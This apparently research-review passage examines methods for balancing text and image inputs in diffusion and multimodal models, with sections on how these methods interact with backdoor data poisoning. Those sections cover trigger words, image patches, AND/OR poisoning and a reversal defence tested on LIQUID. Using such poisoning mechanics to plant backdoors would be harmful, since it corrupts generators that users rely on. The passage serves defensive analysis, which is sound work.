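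| Model | CLIP score (×100), original | With SoftREPA | FID, original | With SoftREPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 26.40 | 27.33 | 24.59 | 23.43 |
| SDXL | 26.76 | 26.80 | 24.69 | 26.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 26.30 | 26.91 | 31.59 | 36.21 |

Prompt match rose in all three models, though barely in SDXL, and FID got worse in two. All three already followed their prompts, so these results are evidence that the loss can strengthen a model's use of text, but not that it can prevent or repair neglect of the prompt.

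One possible reason for the worse FID is that a model can lower a contrastive loss by predicting worse with the wrong prompts, as well as by predicting better with the right one. Lee and colleagues trained the tokens for Stable Diffusion 3 on the contrastive loss alone, and that model's FID rose most. For the other two models they added a little of the ordinary noise loss, which keeps the predictions for matching prompts stable. SDXL's FID rose anyway, so this can't fully explain the increase.

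The loss also doesn't require a model to use the whole prompt. On GenEval, the tokens raised Stable Diffusion 3's score for drawing two requested objects from 0.86 to 0.95 but lowered its counting score from 0.56 to 0.29. Lee and colleagues say that diffusion models tend to increase agreement with the text by drawing more copies of the named object. The choice of mismatched prompts may contribute. The loss usually contrasts a caption about three dogs with captions about kitchens and trains, and the word "dogs" is enough to tell them apart. Mismatched prompts that differ from the right one in a single detail would be a stricter test.

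On poisoned data, this weakness could help the attacker. If a batch of four contains one poisoned pair, the trigger word alone distinguishes that pair's prompt from the other three, so the loss rewards the model for relying on the trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, about 97% of poisoned pairs would share a batch only with clean pairs. The loss would penalise the model for ignoring the rest of a triggered prompt only when two poisoned prompts with the same target were in the same batch. Lee and colleagues leave poisoning to future work.

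*CARE*, from September 2026, acts on the network's internal representations instead of its predictions. If $z_i$ is the $d$-dimensional representation of picture $i$ and $s_{ij}$ the similarity of two prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, the added term is, up to constants,

$$L_{\text{CARE}}=\log\sum_{i,j}\left[1-(1-\alpha)s_{ij}\right]e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/d}$$

Minimising this loss pushes representations apart. At $\alpha=0.5$, it pushes two pictures with the same prompt apart half as strongly as two with completely different prompts. The text-to-image test used a 24-layer model trained from scratch on 595,000 captioned pictures. The test also included a plain "dispersive" loss, which pushes all pictures apart equally.

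| Added loss | FID, 200,000 steps | CLIP score | FID, 300,000 steps | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.32 | 18.25 | 8.77 | 18.92 |
| Dispersive | 9.98 | 18.60 | 7.44 | 19.21 |
| CARE | 9.44 | 18.54 | 7.02 | 19.16 |

CARE gave the best FID, but taking the prompts into account didn't improve prompt match, which was slightly better with the plain version. When each was combined with a method that aligns the model's features with those of a pretrained image network, CARE led by 0.06.

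The formula does not penalise prompt neglect. Different pictures have different noisy latents, so a denoiser could spread out its representations without using the prompts. The paper also reports that CARE brings the representations closer to the text, but its test measures what the model extracts from pictures, because the model is given a clean picture and an empty prompt, and a linear layer is then trained to predict the caption's vector.

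### Dropping inputs at random

A simpler way to stop a model from relying on one input is to remove that input from some training examples. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compared this with other methods on classifiers that combine sound and pictures. On CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors speaking with different emotions, randomly dropping the sound during training raised accuracy from 51.7% to 54.4%, and dropping the picture raised it to 53.3%. On Kinetics-Sounds, a set of clips of human actions, dropping the picture helped more, raising accuracy from 59.8% to 61.3%, compared with 60.3% for dropping the sound. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) drops the features of whichever input currently dominates, with a probability that changes during training.

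Diffusion models already train with prompt dropout, because classifier-free guidance needs predictions both with and without the prompt. But dropout doesn't ensure that the two predictions differ. If the captions are unrelated to the images, the predictions will be the same no matter how often training drops the prompt. Examples without a prompt also don't train the model to use text.

In a text-to-image model, the input that competes with the prompt is the half-finished picture, so balancing would mean removing the picture. Noise already does this at the noisiest timesteps, where almost nothing of the picture remains and the prompt is the main source of information about it. Training more on those timesteps would therefore be the nearest equivalent to dropping the dominant input, although none of these experiments tried it.

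When a backdoor has two triggers, a word in the caption and a patch in the image, dropout also creates training examples that AND poisoning otherwise lacks. Blanking the caption of an example with both triggers leaves only the patch, still paired with the attacker's target. Brooks and colleagues blanked only the instruction in 5% of examples. At that rate, about 320 of the 64,000 examples in one of Wang and colleagues' AND runs at 10% poisoning would have had just the patch. Their OR runs at 10% had about 6,400 such examples, and the stop sign still had almost no effect, so dropout at the usual rates probably wouldn't change which trigger the model responds to.

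### Slowing the input that leads

Peng and colleagues' own method reduces the gradient of the stronger input while training is under way. Their classifier adds up the contributions of a sound encoder and a picture encoder in its last layer, so they can work out what probability each input alone would give to the right answer. Call the batch totals of these probabilities $S_a$ for sound and $S_v$ for the picture. The ratio for sound is $\rho_a=S_a/S_v$, and its gradient is multiplied by

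$$k_a=\begin{cases}1-\tanh(\alpha\rho_a)&\text{if }\rho_a>1\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the sound alone gives the right answer an average probability of 0.6 and the picture alone gives it 0.3. The ratio is 2. With $\alpha=0.5$, the multiplier is $1-\tanh(1)$, or 0.24. If the gradient for one weight in the sound encoder is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the weight moves by 0.00048 instead of 0.002. The picture encoder's updates are not reduced. The multiplier drops abruptly from 1 to 0.54 when the ratio rises just above 1, so an input with a tiny lead loses almost half its gradient.

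Random variation in gradients between batches helps networks generalise, and smaller gradients also carry less of it. Peng and colleagues therefore add random noise of the same size as that variation, and this noise makes a large difference.

| Training on CREMA-D | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.7% |
| Scaled gradients only | 59.0% |
| Added noise only | 60.2% |
| Both | 61.9% |

Noise alone, which does nothing to balance the inputs, gave most of the improvement. Scaling the gradients also helped without the noise, so the two gains overlap, but the full method's accuracy is weak evidence that imbalance was the main problem. On the larger VGGSound dataset, the full method raised accuracy from 49.1% to 50.6%, and noise alone reached 50.3%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the encoders in the balanced model still did worse than the best model trained on one input.

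This method is hard to apply to a diffusion model for two reasons. First, Adam, a common optimiser for fine-tuning generators, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which largely cancels any steady scaling. On CREMA-D, the gain fell from about 10 points with plain gradient descent to 5 with Adam. Second, a denoiser has no last layer where the inputs' contributions add up, so a trainer would have to blank each input in turn, measure how much the error rises, and then decide which weights belong to which input. In InstructPix2Pix, the key and value matrices of cross-attention process the text and the extra first-layer channels process the photograph, but most of the network processes both.

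Gat, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Bias in Multi-modal Classifiers*, put the balance into the loss. They reward the model when its output varies with each input, measured by functional entropy. For a non-negative function $f$ of a random input, that is

$$\text{Ent}(f)=\mathbb{E}[f\log f]-\mathbb{E}[f]\log\mathbb{E}[f]$$

which is zero if $f$ never changes. Functional entropy is hard to compute, so they use the log-Sobolev inequality, which for standard Gaussian noise gives

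$$\text{Ent}(f)\leq\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}{f}\right]$$

The right-hand side can be computed from gradients alone, but it is only an upper bound on the entropy, so raising it doesn't guarantee that the entropy rises too. The method achieved the best results of its time on two question-answering datasets, VQA-CPv2 (pictures) and SocialIQ (videos), and also helped on coloured handwritten digits. These are all classification tasks. In an image generator, a similar term would prevent the model from ignoring the text completely, but the model could satisfy it by changing the picture in ways unrelated to what the words mean.

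### Combining gradients that conflict

Scaling a gradient changes its length but not its direction, so it can't resolve a conflict between two objectives. Javaloy and colleagues identify the parts of a network where gradients from several kinds of data meet, which they call impartiality blocks, and apply existing multi-task learning methods there. This procedure improved text in their three autoencoders but left house numbers near chance in two of them. It also adds computation, which they suggest reducing with a less modular design.

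Wei and Hu (2024), in *MMPareto*, study a conflict that balancing itself can create. A common remedy for a neglected input is to give it a loss of its own in addition to the joint loss. The encoder for that input then receives two gradients, $g_m$ from the joint loss and $g_u$ from its own, and Wei and Hu found that these sometimes point in opposing directions. The Pareto method from multi-task learning looks for the shortest weighted average of the two:

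$$\min_{0\leq a\leq1}\lVert a\,g_m+(1-a)\,g_u\rVert^2$$

If $g_m=(1,0)$ and $g_u=(-1,2)$, their plain sum is $(0,2)$, and a small step along it does not reduce the joint loss. The shortest weighted average has $a=0.75$ and equals $(0.5,0.5)$, and a small step along it reduces both losses equally.

On Kinetics-Sounds, however, the Pareto method did worse than plain addition. Wei and Hu attribute this to the method giving more weight to the shorter gradient, as in the example. The joint loss has the shorter gradient because it is easier to minimise with every input available, and its gradient also varies less from batch to batch. The combined gradient therefore has less noise, and the network generalises less well. Their method, MMPareto, keeps a direction that improves both losses but makes the step longer. It improved accuracy on several classification tasks, and the video encoder outperformed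 one trained on video alone. As with Peng and colleagues' method, part of the apparent effect of balance seems to come from the amount of noise in training.

### Training more on the weaker input

Ma, Chen and Deng (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning Balance and Sufficiency through Data Remixing*, leave the gradients alone and change the examples. After a period of ordinary training, their algorithm repeats two steps:

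1. For each example, it computes the prediction from each input alone and measures how far that prediction is from a uniform guess, using KL divergence. It keeps the input whose prediction is closest to a guess and sets the others to zero.
2. It sorts the results into batches that contain only one kind of input, and trains on those.

For example, with four classes, sound might give probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while the picture gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The divergences are 0.45 and 0.05, so the algorithm keeps the picture. Separate batches matter because examples of different kinds in one batch can still pull shared weights in different directions.

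The divergence measures confidence without checking it against the right answer, so if the prediction from the sound were confident but wrong, the algorithm would still treat the sound as the stronger input and train on the picture. Even so, adding the algorithm to existing classifiers raised accuracy by about 6.5% on CREMA-D and 3.4% on Kinetics-Sounds. A denoiser doesn't output class probabilities, so a version for image generators would need another way to choose the weaker input, such as comparing prediction errors.

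### Changing the representations

Chaudhuri and colleagues, who attribute collapse to shared neurons, change the encoders. Their first remedy, cross-modal distillation, replaces the neglected input's encoder in the combined model with one trained by imitation. When the model used several inputs, imitating them in order from weakest to strongest worked best.

Their faster method, explicit basis reallocation, adds a small encoder and decoder to each input's existing encoder, and a discriminator $\psi$ that tries to tell which input a representation came from. If $g_i$ is the encoder for input $i$ up to the point where the discriminator sees its output, $L_{\text{md}}$ the discriminator's loss and $L_{\text{sem}}$ the loss on the actual task, each training step makes these updates, leaving out the learning rate:

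$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\nabla_\psi L_{\text{md}}\qquad\qquad g_i\leftarrow g_i-\nabla_{g_i}L_{\text{sem}}+\nabla_{g_i}L_{\text{md}}$$

The discriminator learns to tell the representations of different inputs apart, while the encoders learn to make them harder to distinguish, until they look alike. The decoder then expands each representation to its original size. On hospital records and spoken digits, the method achieved the best results when an input was missing at test time, which is a demanding test of whether a classifier can use the remaining inputs.

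Making the representations of different inputs alike suits a classifier whose inputs are all evidence for the same label. An editing model needs the photograph to determine what to keep and the instruction to determine what to change, so a representation that doesn't distinguish the two could lose information needed for the edit. The task loss should discourage this, but there are no results for a diffusion model showing how well it does so.

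Fusion can also damage the strongest input. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, trained classifiers to recognise kinds of humour from text, sound and video. Text alone gave 74.9% accuracy. After training with symmetric attention, in which every input attends to every other, the text pathway alone reached only 56.4%. Part of that drop may come from the test, which, as they describe it, skips the attention layer and passes the text representation straight to a classifier trained on that layer's output.

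Their alternative, from August 2026, lets the dominant input through unchanged and has the others attend to it. If $h_m$ is the representation of input $m$ and $m^*$ is the dominant input, the output of fusion is

$$o_m=\begin{cases}h_m&\text{if }m=m^*\\\text{Attend}(h_m,\text{all other inputs})&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The dominant input also keeps a frozen copy of its own classifier, so its accuracy can't fall. The pathway therefore survived in every configuration because the design guaranteed it. The better evidence is that the complete model beat the strongest single input by up to 8.25%, although it also benefited from other measures. Distillation strengthened the weaker encoders before fusion, and after 15 epochs, training masked one or two of the three inputs in 60% of examples.

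Among image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 keeps its text vectors fixed, much as this design shields its dominant input. Stable Diffusion 3 lets them change along with the picture, and *Prompt Reinjection* found that prompt details fade as the vectors change. Keeping the text vectors fixed might therefore preserve those details, but it would not help with a neglected photograph, and it would also preserve any working trigger in the text.

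### Training on shared pairs in both directions

Of all this work, an experiment by Braun and colleagues on the unified model LIQUID comes closest to a test under attack. In the poisoned data, some pairs link a trigger word to a target picture, and others link that picture to a chosen text.

Unified models learn from captioned pictures in two directions, text to picture and picture to text. Some developers use the same pair for both directions, and others don't. Braun and colleagues reversed pairs at random, so the model saw each direction equally often.

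| Target | Both outputs corrupted, fixed direction | Both outputs corrupted, random direction | FID, fixed | FID, random | POPE, fixed | POPE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow flag | 48.4% | 0% | 11.48 | 12.38 | 75.93 | 76.38 |
| Anarchy symbol | 57.2% | 2.4% | 10.62 | 12.06 | 76.07 | 77.93 |
| Pear logo | 28.3% | 7.8% | 10.78 | 12.27 | 77.36 | 76.98 |

The defence cost 0.9 to 1.5 points of FID and left the model's accuracy on questions about pictures roughly where it was.

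It works because both kinds of poisoned pair contain the same picture. When training reverses the first kind, the model has to produce the prompt with the trigger word after seeing the picture. The second kind trains it to produce the attacker's text after the same picture. These targets conflict, which breaks the link from picture to text.

A model that had learned both contradictory lessons equally well would still write the attacker's text about half the time, which would cut joint success for the anarchy symbol from 57% to about 29%. Joint success actually fell to 2.4%, so the contradiction explains only part of the drop. Reversal also halves the number of examples that teach the model to draw the target. And if the clean pairs are also reversed, thousands of examples teach the model to write an ordinary caption for a picture, and such captions are far more like the triggered prompt than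 the attacker's text. Braun and colleagues report only the joint rate for this experiment, so it isn't clear how often the picture alone was still corrupted. They say the method doesn't eliminate backdoors in a single modality. Reversal doesn't contradict the link from the trigger word to the target picture, so that part of the attack can survive.

The defence also works only if the developer controls the training and has unknowingly taken in poisoned data. An attacker who runs the training can leave the reversal out. Someone who downloads the finished model can't restore the contradiction by training on clean pairs in both directions, because the contradiction depends on the attacker's pictures being in the data. For that case, Braun and colleagues suggest separate screening for backdoors and checks on generated images, but say it is not yet known whether these work for unified token-by-token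 models.

The experiment covers one model and three targets, and it leaves out Janus-Pro, on which the rainbow-flag attack had succeeded far more often. It also addresses a different problem from backdoor modality collapse, because a single text trigger affected two outputs.

### Strengthening the text without training

In October 2026, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, made a finished model rely more on its prompt for another reason, to stop it from copying training images. Most earlier methods for this weaken the prompt, since memorised prompts have an unusually strong effect. Joo and colleagues spread each patch's attention across neighbouring words, then double the weight of the words and cut the weight of the padding after them to a tenth. If $A$ holds the attention weights, $B$ does the spreading and $\Lambda$ holds the multipliers,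 the new weights are

$$\hat A=(1-\alpha)A+\alpha B(A)\Lambda$$

Suppose all of a patch's attention falls on one word in the middle of a long prompt. With $\alpha=1$ and the narrowest spread in the paper's example, that word keeps 40% of it. Doubling the attention raises the word's share to 80% of the original amount and the total across the prompt's words to 200%, so the word matters less than before and the prompt as a whole matters more. The spreading applies only to the early steps, such as the first 5 of 50 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

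They tested the method on 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0. On version 1.4, at the same degree of copying, its pictures matched their prompts better (CLIP score 0.273) than those from a rival method that adjusts the starting noise (0.265). The same settings also reduced copying in DeepFloyd IF, a different kind of diffusion model.

This result shows that how strongly a prompt affects the picture is different from how much of the prompt the model uses. The method does little against neglect caused by training, because doubling the text's contribution can't help if the denoiser has stopped responding to it. It is also not a defence against backdoors, which Joo and colleagues did not test. A trigger word is part of the prompt, so the method would spread and amplify its influence along with that of the other words.

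### How balancing could help the weaker trigger

Wang and colleagues mention several balancing methods as related work but try none of them. Their results give some reason for caution. The patches worked on their own but had much less effect when a word competed with them. A balancing method would try to increase the patch's influence, because it can't distinguish an attacker's patch from a legitimate input that the model neglects.

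The result would depend on the poisoned data. Under OR poisoning, the model fits the data best if it responds to either trigger alone. Successful balancing would move it towards that solution, giving the editing service two working triggers instead of one, so a filter on instructions would no longer be enough. The trigger word would probably remain almost as effective, because responding to it still helps the model fit the data.

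Regularisation could have more effect on AND poisoning. In the earlier toy model, the word supplied 92% of the output and the patch 8%. Equal gradients would give them 50% each, so either trigger alone would take the output only halfway to the target. That would make the attack harder for someone who can change only the text. In a real denoiser, though, guidance might turn that halfway shift into a complete change of picture. Data remixing would instead blank the word wherever it is the stronger input, creating patch-only examples that train the patch to work alone.

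Balancing also wouldn't remove some of the proposed causes of the collapse. For example, a larger gradient for the patch wouldn't end its conflict with the copying task.

Existing measurements could settle this. A researcher could train matched models with and without a balancing method, under both kinds of poisoning, and test them with Wang and colleagues' four combinations of triggers. If the patch alone had a larger effect on the balanced models, balancing would have strengthened the weaker trigger. Swapping ordinary prompts on the same models would show whether balancing had also worked as intended. Until someone runs that experiment, anyone who can't rule out poisoned training data has good reason to screen every input for triggers before balancing them.
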